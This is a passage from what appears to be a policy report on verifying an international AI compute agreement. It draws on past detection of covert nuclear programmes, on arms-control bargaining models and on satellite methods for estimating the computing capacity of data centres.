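In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons, then enlarged its weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Western governments had suspicions and satellite photographs for years, but learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts toured several sites in 1991 but still could not prove that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. A second senior defector, Ken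 Alibek, gave a fuller account after leaving for the United States in 1992.

**Iraq** used calutrons, machines that separate uranium with large magnets. The Americans had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient. Iraq built them because the knowledge was freely available, and apparently few outsiders were looking for such an old method. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha without noticing the secret work under way in the same complex. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. A defector described the equipment, inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks driving away with it, and samples from the sites helped disprove Iraq's cover stories. A whole method of enrichment had gone unrecognised for about nine years, so it is hard to call the case an intelligence success. The National Academies do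 count it as one for the Americans, who had long suspected Iraq and had identified key facilities by the time of the war, but they acknowledge that the programme was larger than anyone had believed.

**Natanz** became public when an Iranian opposition group announced it. Baker thinks there is a persuasive argument that American intelligence had already told the IAEA. Either way, the first lead came from outside the IAEA's own inspections, which then covered only what Iran had declared. The plant was still unfinished, and once it was public Iran had to let the inspectors in.

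**Syria** is the best-documented case because American intelligence officials explained their reasoning step by step in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008):

1. From about 2001 they knew that North Korean nuclear officials were meeting senior Syrians, and by 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear.
2. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region, without an exact location.
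3. A search of satellite images of the region then turned up a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. Older images showed it already complete from outside.
4. In the spring of 2007 they obtained dozens of handheld photographs, some of the interior during construction, which showed the reactor vessel and the tubes for its control rods.
5. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images, to confirm that the photographs came from that building.

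The Syrians hid the building's outline, which resembled that of the North Korean reactor, behind thin outer walls and a false roof. They built it in a canyon, and it needed no cooling tower because pipes carried the cooling water to the river. No power lines led out of the site. One official said the building had no external features that identified it as a reactor. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007. By then the reactor could have started at any time, although the officials thought weeks or months of testing would probably come first. Several years later, the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

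**Fordow** is a plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Because Natanz was already under inspection, American officials reasoned that any secret production would need another site, and their agencies looked for one. Spy satellites recorded the digging, according to Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*. But a tunnel on a Revolutionary Guard base can serve many purposes, and the government talking points published as *Official Comments Qom Disclosure* show that the agencies did not become more confident that it was for enrichment until 2009. In the *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said that they had watched the site for several years. They believed that it would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, and this number was evidence of the plant's purpose because it was far too few for commercial fuel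 but enough for a bomb or two a year.

The officials also said that construction had begun before March 2007, when Iran stopped accepting that it had to declare new plants immediately. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) points out that they gave no specific evidence for the date. Iran claimed to have started only in 2008. The date matters legally and determines whether the agencies found the plant early or late.

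Satellites helped in both the Syrian and Fordow cases by locating a building or a tunnel, usually after another source had told analysts roughly where to look or what to expect. But satellite photographs alone did not establish what was going on inside in any of the cases in the table. That limitation mattered less at Krasnoyarsk, where the rule concerned the radar's position and direction, than it would under a rule against an enrichment plant or an undeclared training run.

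Inspectors rarely found hidden sites without help. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it used special powers granted after the war.

### The programmes missing from the list

The table can include only programmes that have been discovered, so it is not evidence that hidden programmes always come to light. If states had run ten secret programmes and four were still secret, a list of known cases would contain only the six that had been found.

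The National Academies conclude that "in every known case" American intelligence learned of a nuclear weapons effort early and well before there was a bomb. The word "known" limits this claim more than the Academies seem to intend, because an effort that nobody discovered would not be counted. The times to discovery are too short for the same reason, since a site that opened in 2005 and takes thirty years to find is not yet in the data.

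Programmes that ended or became known for reasons other than detection are a somewhat fairer test, because they did not have to be detected to make the list. Whether they were detected depended on who was looking. According to the National Academies, the United States had early indications of efforts, later abandoned, in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Sweden. The IAEA, by Baker's account, missed both Yugoslavia's weapons research and South Korea's purchases abroad. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them, and then revealed them itself in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since the 1970s, and a Soviet satellite had found what looked like a test site in 1977, but outsiders could not confirm the number of bombs until South Africa opened its records.

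Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit suspicious places outside the declared sites, usually with 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret plant for nuclear material while under such a protocol. This may be because the protocol deters or detects cheating, because few states with such plans accept it, or because a state has built a plant without being caught. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that these powers do not guarantee that inspectors will find every undeclared activity.

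### Nuclear material accounting

Inspectors can also check whether material is missing from sites they already know about. If a declared plant has produced more material than it can account for, some of it may have gone to a site that nobody has found. The IAEA's system for these checks has three main parts.

The **significant quantity** is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a first bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect losses of this size.

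**The timeliness goals** set how quickly inspectors aim to detect diverted nuclear material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into part of a weapon. The standard goals are one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for those materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

**Material unaccounted for** is the gap between what the books say should be present and what inspectors measure:

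material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

The same arithmetic works on a whole plant. In an example from the National Academies, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235 enters the plant. It comes out as 4 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, which contains the other 3.5. If the depleted uranium contained noticeably less uranium-235 than recorded, someone might have removed extra enriched uranium.

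In a real plant, the measured amount of nuclear material almost never matches the records exactly, because powder sticks to pipes, instruments have errors, and old records are poor. These problems can produce a large discrepancy without any theft. The United States cannot account for 2.8 tons of plutonium, about 2.5 per cent of all it ever acquired and equal to 350 significant quantities.

A cheating state cannot safely hide as much material as the whole margin of error, however. Suppose a country holds 100 tons and inspectors can estimate this to within 2 tons, with 95 per cent confidence. They raise an alarm if the declared amount falls below their range. If the country hides 0.4 tons, the National Academies calculate a 94 per cent chance that it escapes detection. If it hides the full 2 tons, the chance drops to 50 per cent, because it escapes only when the inspectors' estimate is at or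 below the true figure. So a state that wants to be confident of escaping can hide only about a fifth of the margin of error. For Russia and the United States, that is still enough material for several hundred weapons, compared with one or two dozen for China, France or Britain.

South Africa is the most favourable real example. It had a small programme and gave the IAEA production records, access to any relevant site and interviews with former staff. Inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day, and their total matched the declaration to within 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the highly enriched uranium. The IAEA counts that amount as one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, so even with full cooperation inspectors could not quite rule out that this much was missing.

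Inspectors also find it harder to account for material at plants with higher throughput, because the same percentage error covers more material while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Goldston, Walker and Glaser describe commercial centrifuge plants as a substantial challenge to timely detection in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*. AI chips might be easier to account for, since they can be counted individually and, unlike uranium, don't build up in pipes.

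### New tools for hiding and finding

Most of these estimates assume the technology of the 1990s and 2000s. Allison and Herzog (2025) ask in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* whether newer tools will end the period in which others could usually detect a nuclear programme. Among the tools that help concealment, they list 3D printing of centrifuge rotors, simulations that replace visible tests, and AI models that supply expertise a state would otherwise have to recruit. Daily commercial satellite images, better heat sensors, and software that compares trade, shipping and financial records help detection.

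Allison and Herzog express the contest as a single number, the concealers' capability minus the detectors'. They set today's values at 20 and 50, which gives −30, and a positive result would mean that hiding is more likely to succeed. They chose these values to reflect a consensus that detectors are ahead and did not measure them. In the model, concealment improves along a smooth S-shaped curve driven by commercial investment, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a scandal such as Iraq. Under these assumptions, uncertainty about who is ahead grows over time. They present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. The assumption that detection lags is at least consistent with the Iraqi case, where the IAEA gained new powers six years after the discovery. They also acknowledge the opposing argument that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes.

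The effect probably differs from one signature to another. Printing parts domestically would remove some of the foreign purchases that intelligence agencies follow. Expertise from AI could reduce the number of people involved, which may matter more because insiders have so often supplied the decisive evidence. The National Academies thought in 2005 that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people for a secret production programme, any one of whom might talk. Software does not reduce the heat of a plutonium reactor or the tons of uranium that an enrichment plant consumes. Laser enrichment might take up less space than centrifuges, and the National Academies' 2021 report warns that work on detection has concentrated on centrifuges and neglected lasers. Iraq's calutrons, which used an old enrichment method, escaped notice through similar neglect.

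## Why states accept or refuse inspectors

Inspectors with free access could have settled most of the hidden cases quickly. American intelligence took about six years to establish that the building at al Kibar held a reactor, which anyone inside would have recognised. States with nothing forbidden to hide have also refused inspectors, even though a refusal looks like an admission of guilt and letting them in could apparently prove that the state is keeping to an agreement.

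*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse inspectors because of what else the inspectors might learn. Access that shows whether a military base holds banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to let the monitoring side learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

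### A deal that fails although both sides would gain

Their model has two states, A and B, which divide something of value in each of an endless series of rounds. B can try to build a new weapon, and A can offer B a larger share in return for restraint. A round goes like this:

1. A proposes a division, or else takes a costly action such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game.
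2. B decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B has accepted, it decides in secret whether to pay for an attempt at arming. The attempt may fail, but everyone sees a success.
4. At the start of the next round, A may receive a signal that B made an attempt. The signal never accuses an innocent B. It can miss a guilty one, though less often if B has admitted monitors.

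A closed deal relies on A's own satellites and spies, and an open deal adds inspectors or other cooperation. Either kind has to deter cheating, which requires that

chance of exposure × what the deal saves ≥ chance of success × what B gains by arming − cost of the attempt

A deal that admits inspectors must also be safe for the inspected state. The inspecting state could use what its inspectors have learned to attack, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If these two options are together worth more than the deal's total benefits, one side will break it.

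Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose the benefits are worth 10 in total, and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. If A and B fought now, A would get 5, B would get 3, and the fighting would destroy the other 2. If B armed before they fought, B would get 8 and A only 1. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Without a deal, A fights immediately, because waiting while B tries to arm is worth slightly less than 5 to A. Both would be better off with a peaceful split that gave A 6 and B 4.

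Suppose A's satellites and spies detect 10 per cent of failed attempts. B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.8. Its chance of exposure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Exposure would lose it at most the 2 that the deal saves, so the expected penalty is at most 0.9 × 0.28 × 2, or about 0.5. The gain exceeds the penalty, so B would cheat. A knows this, so a closed deal fails.

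Inspectors detect more, but they also learn things that would help A in a conflict:

| Monitoring | Failed attempts detected | Conflict payoffs (A, B) | B's gain from cheating | Expected penalty | Value of breaking the deal, both sides combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 10% | 5, 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Does not apply |
| Light inspections | 35% | 6, 2 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 8.9 |
| Thorough inspections | 60% | 7, 1 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 9.8 |

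Light inspections are safe for B but still leave cheating worthwhile. Thorough inspections deter cheating but are unsafe, because A could secure 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 by attacking and B could get 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) − 0.1 = 3.5 by expelling the inspectors and arming. Together these come to 9.8, but only 9 of the original 10 remains to be shared after the current round. If the payoffs change steadily with the level of inspection, no intermediate level works either, since deterrence requires a detection rate of at least 51 per cent and inspections are safe only up to 38 per cent.

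If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, light inspections with a 31 per cent detection rate would be enough. The deal fails because they also learn other things. Coe and Vaynman show more generally that without the trade-off, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect.

Monitoring must detect arming more reliably when arming is quick or has large effects. Monitoring can be looser under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a total ban, because one extra warhead matters less. Similarly, a compute treaty would need closer monitoring if both sides believed that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive.

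In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state may refuse inspectors solely to protect its position in a conflict. Without a deal, B keeps monitors out even though A already knows that B is arming, so B gains nothing by concealing the arming itself.

### Iraq, the Admiralty and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods, mostly by examining what officials wrote and said about inspections at the time.

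By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction concerned a few kinds of site, especially Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was meanwhile encouraging coups, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. In 2002, the intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because they expected a skilled concealer to leave no direct evidence.

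Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted, but they can't show that Washington would have accepted a clean report.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow a hull that took years to build. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Britain thought those limits would need inspectors, and the Admiralty did not want foreigners to discover that some war stocks had fallen "to a dangerously low level". If France found out, Britain's promise to defend it against Germany would lose its value. An AI company or government that has fallen behind might also refuse inspectors to hide its weakness.

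During the Cold War both superpowers worried about the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The Americans sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, expecting Moscow to refuse. In the early 1980s they demanded access to missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that Soviet inspectors with the same rights would learn too much. The two sides signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after the Americans devised a narrower check, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

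The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The officials' own words are more persuasive, because they show that states refused inspectors partly out of fear of what the inspectors would learn.

### Where silos, laboratories and AI clusters fall

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast someone could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, they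 learn more about other systems that use the same technology or stand next to it.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Intrusive inspections are tolerable, as with nuclear technology |
| Wide use | Outside monitoring or restricted inspections, as with warships | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons and, since 1970, satellites |

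Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 episodes. They graded 23 as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral.

That record is probably too good. Biological technology since 1953 and chemical technology have identical scores, with low distinguishability, narrow military use and wide civilian use, yet Vaynman and Volpe put biology in the dead zone and chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors and the biological one has none, but the two variables did not predict that difference. Vaynman and Volpe also count both successful treaties and a failed negotiation over early rockets as strong support in the category that includes nuclear technology. The scheme is useful for identifying obstacles but much less reliable for forecasting.

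Coe and Vaynman give the usual explanation for why the 1972 missile agreement succeeded where talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964, which is that satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American analysts could already identify the main Soviet launch facilities in 1962 but could not tell military from civilian use, because both programmes shared rockets and launch pads. By about 1970 military missiles were in silos, and space rockets had become larger and had their own launch sites. Better satellites and the separation of the two programmes presumably both helped. The separation suggests that governments could make data centres easier to monitor by changing how they build them, for instance by keeping large training clusters apart from commercial ones.

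Missile silos are easy to tell from civilian facilities and have one narrow use, while biological laboratories are part of a large civilian industry, and military ones are hard to tell from the rest. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the "dead zone", where military and civilian systems look alike and the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. They are extrapolating, because their data leave out components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors, and they admit that states have had little to gain from limiting most of these.

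A treaty that limits the number of chips or the size of a training run would also be easier to monitor in one respect, because inspectors wouldn't have to know whether a model is for military or civilian use. A data center is large and fixed but full of other people's work, so it is closer to warships than to biology. The computation inside is hard to distinguish and just as integrated, so it seems to belong in the dead zone, at least until someone devises a narrower check like the missile sensor.

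### What outside monitoring costs

Satellites and spies don't require a state's consent or bring foreigners into its laboratories, so an agreement that can rely on them avoids the trade-off. Their limitations become clear when a state thinks it has found something suspicious.

A state's evidence of a violation may be too secret to show. A government that publishes an intercepted message shows the accused which channel to close. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this "disclosure dilemma", in which revealing a violation reduces the ability to detect the next one or weakens other states' reasons to comply. The United States did not publicly present its photographs of the Syrian reactor until the year after Israel bombed it. Coe and Vaynman's model omits this problem because it assumes that state A's signal that state B has cheated is public. In practice,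 a state might be certain of a breach and still be unable to persuade the allies whose sanctions it needs.

An accused state can also deny the charge, as Moscow did for six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Denials are credible because outside monitoring is sometimes wrong, as it probably was about the Sudanese factory at al-Shifa. Coe and Vaynman assume no false alarms. They say a modest rate would not change their results, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, since a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. An innocent state has few ways to clear itself without admitting inspectors.

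Finally, one state may be able to monitor the other more easily. When both states can arm in the model, a closed deal requires good enough monitoring of both. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA expected the United States to gain more general information from mutual inspection, because Soviet society was closed and the Soviet Union could already learn much about America without inspectors. Today China may find monitoring easier than the United States does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes security at leading American AI companies as lax and Chinese companies as harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese firms release their models openly. The United States might therefore need inspectors to get assurance that China could get by spying, and China would have little reason to admit them.

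### Better sensors and unwanted inference

If satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis keep improving, states could verify more while intruding less. Coe and Vaynman list better sensors, neutral inspectors and more open societies among the things that make agreements easier. In the numerical example, raising outside detection from 10 to 31 per cent would make a deal possible without inspectors.

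Daley (2026), who proposed the bargain for warning in *Proving the Negative*, thinks this account is incomplete. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that a state handed over for another purpose. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what a rival could infer from the stored data in ten years, with better systems.

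Daley expects these effects to reinforce one another:

1. A state fears what its rival will infer, so it supplies less data.
2. Less data leaves more doubt about compliance.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which revives the original fear.

The third step has a precedent in the test ban debate. A country can muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and opponents of a ban could treat any remaining chance of a hidden test as a reason to reject it. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that even when instruments can measure the remaining risk, politicians decide how much of it to accept.

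Under the proposed remedy, which Daley calls filterability, the monitoring system itself should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources. The missile-factory sensor was a simple filter of this kind. Daley cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrowly defined tasks but says that nobody knows whether filtering can work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

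The optimistic view and Daley's mostly concern different data, so they are easier to reconcile than they seem. States photograph each other's data centres with or without a treaty, so an agreement that relies on those photographs exposes little that was safe before. Better sensors should help monitors locate large clusters. Daley's argument applies to the logs, inventories and usage reports that a state would supply only under an agreement, and that a monitor would need to check a training run. Even for these data, the feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet observed it in an AI agreement. Better analysis could also let monitors manage with less data. Whether it helps or hurts depends on whether detection improves faster than inference, which no one has measured.

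### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the reasoning. A state that builds such a system could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Either outcome harms rivals, so they would threaten to sabotage the project first, for example by cyberattack, and the threat might be enough to stop it.

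Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI project. It must therefore know how far the rival has got. The proposal includes communication and some verification, but much of this knowledge would come from espionage.

Critics doubt that states can reliably monitor AI development from outside. The AI Frontiers essay describes two ways such monitoring could fail. A state may miss progress that comes from a new algorithm, which leaves no trace in chip purchases or construction. Senior officials in Washington professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A state may also mistake harmless activity for a threat and attack. China might be stockpiling chips for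 a national cloud service while American analysts conclude that it is racing ahead. If progress is fast enough, even accurate information may arrive too late to use. Each side would then be tempted to strike on weak evidence, particularly if it expected the other to do the same.

Other objections concern the threshold itself. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and the Modern War Institute questions whether great powers would recognise the critical point before a rival passed it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. A company can hardly aim for that level of security, and an intruder who can monitor a model's progress may also be able to steal the model.

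Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But the risk of sabotage makes good information more important without making it easier to get. A treaty would at least give analysts something definite to look for, such as an undeclared data centre or an unreported training run. Under MAIM, they have to judge how close a rival is to a system that nobody has built before.

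Threats of sabotage would also make a later treaty harder to reach. A government that expects an attack will treat the layout, power supply and weak points of its data centres as targeting information, and inspectors would learn much of this by doing their job.

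## Recognising and measuring a data centre in satellite images

With or without a treaty, a government that worries about a rival's AI programme has to recognise the rival's data centres and estimate how much computing power they hold. The most detailed public work on this comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, and from the Federation of American Scientists. Both rely mainly on commercial satellite images. Intelligence agencies have sharper images, so a government could probably do at least as well.

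### What the satellites record

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight and produce images that look like aerial photographs, but they cannot take images of the ground through cloud or in the dark. Radar satellites work in both conditions because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Their images show shapes and metal surfaces but no colour, and are harder to read. Radar could help a good deal over cloudy countries, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* leaves both radar and heat imaging to future research.

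How much an analyst can recognise depends mostly on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers:

- **10 metres.** The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at this resolution every few days. Analysts can see cleared land, new roads and the date a roof goes on. A building of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels, but a large cooling fan, 5.5 metres across, is smaller than one.
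- **50 centimetres.** The same fan is now 11 pixels wide. Analysts can tell cooling towers from generators and recognise an electrical substation.
- **30 centimetres or finer.** Analysts can count the small fans on a single cooling unit. A fan one metre wide covers about three pixels.

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which is expensive for a volunteer but trivial for a government. Trained analysts are probably scarcer than images, since much of the work is recognising ordinary industrial equipment from above.

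### The marks of an AI data centre

A data centre's main hall is a large building with a flat, usually pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Warehouses tend to have lorries and loading bays around their edges. Data centres have other equipment there, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on three features which together distinguish them from warehouses and factories:

- Cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, because the chips produce so much heat. Cooling towers have rows of large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many smaller fans on top.
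- Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain narrow boxes without fans, in a regular row along the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is typically an open grey yard with transformers and steel frames. In China and the Gulf it is often inside a building of its own.

Any one of these signs can mislead. A substation may serve a neighbouring factory, and some data centres draw their main supply from a power station miles away. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so they don't appear in optical satellite images.

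The amount of cooling also helps distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI used this difference to assess a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the northern zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that these two buildings probably did not hold powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate.

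They also looked for signs that the other buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan turns between the satellite's recordings of different colours. These signs show only that the cooling is on, and a half-empty building could produce them too.

Analysts who know a company's designs can recognise its data centres even when some identifying features are missing. After a news report placed Amazon data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Such matching would be harder for a military programme that had never built an acknowledged data centre.

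### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images add to public statements at two known sites. The first was a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the regional builder Khazna announced on 15 October 2024. Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each and said that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement supported the claim that work had begun, as it showed the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. A sharper image taken a month later showed that the strip was the start of a road.

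Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The schedule also slipped. Khazna had first promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build. By April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

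Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, but the images still showed its progress more accurately than the press releases did. A treaty monitor would face a harder case, because a cheating state would play down its progress, whereas Khazna exaggerated. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the future site contained only two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, so an analyst with no other information would hardly have picked it out.

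The second site was Colossus, a data centre for about 200,000 AI chips that the American company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the surplus, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines.

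This is the closest thing to a treaty violation in the public record on data centres. The rule limited the number of turbines, which are large and stand outdoors, so outsiders could check compliance by counting them, much as with the 1972 limits on missile silos. But an aeroplane exposed the breach, and a foreign government could not have sent one. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite image would have worked as well, which seems right because its own analyst later counted the turbines in one.

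Satellite images also helped the analyst estimate the site's electricity supply. The local utility had labelled two substations on a satellite picture, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A third, unlabelled substation was about the same size as the second, so the analyst estimated that it could supply another 150 MW. The utility later announced exactly that amount. The estimate relied on the utility's label for the second substation, and a foreign analyst might have to use a substation of known capacity at a similar site elsewhere.

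### From fans to chips

Counting turbines is not enough to verify a treaty that limits chips. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts can hardly tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their view, agrees that optical satellites cannot detect chips, but replies that analysts can still use images to confirm construction and broadly estimate capacity.

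Epoch AI tries to estimate all three quantities. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the institute, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they start from cooling because they often have little direct information about power. The method runs as follows:

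1. Identify the type of cooling. A fan on a cooling tower removes far more heat than one on an air-cooled chiller.
2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter or the unit's floor area.
3. Estimate the cooling capacity of one unit from its fans and size. Epoch AI derived the relationship from the specifications of several hundred cooling products.
4. Convert cooling into IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

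 IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

 The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.
5. Work out which chips the owner probably installed. Unless the owner has said, analysts look at which chips it was acquiring about three months before the building opened.
6. Estimate the number of chips:

 number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

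 The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment.
7. Convert the result into a common unit:

 performance = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip

 H100-equivalents = performance ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP per second

For many servers, the two overheads in step 6 together multiply the power needed per chip by 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts then needs 1,740 watts of IT power, so a 100 MW data centre would hold about 57,000 such chips. Likewise, 10,000 H100s draw 7 MW by themselves but need about 12 MW of IT power.

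The divisor in step 7 is an H100's speed at 8-bit precision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit precision, at which an H100 is half as fast. The two definitions agree for the H100 but can differ for chips whose 8-bit speed is not twice their 16-bit speed, so negotiators would have to choose one.

Epoch AI also estimates the total power a site can draw:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

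Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. The default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

If the owner has revealed how many chips it installed, analysts can estimate the data centre's power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip and by 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting cooling units but can use it less often.

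### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. A close-up of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The published caption gives the model's result as 210.5 MW of cooling and compares it with a state permit, which specifies a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. In the industry's usual conversion, a flow of three gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat:

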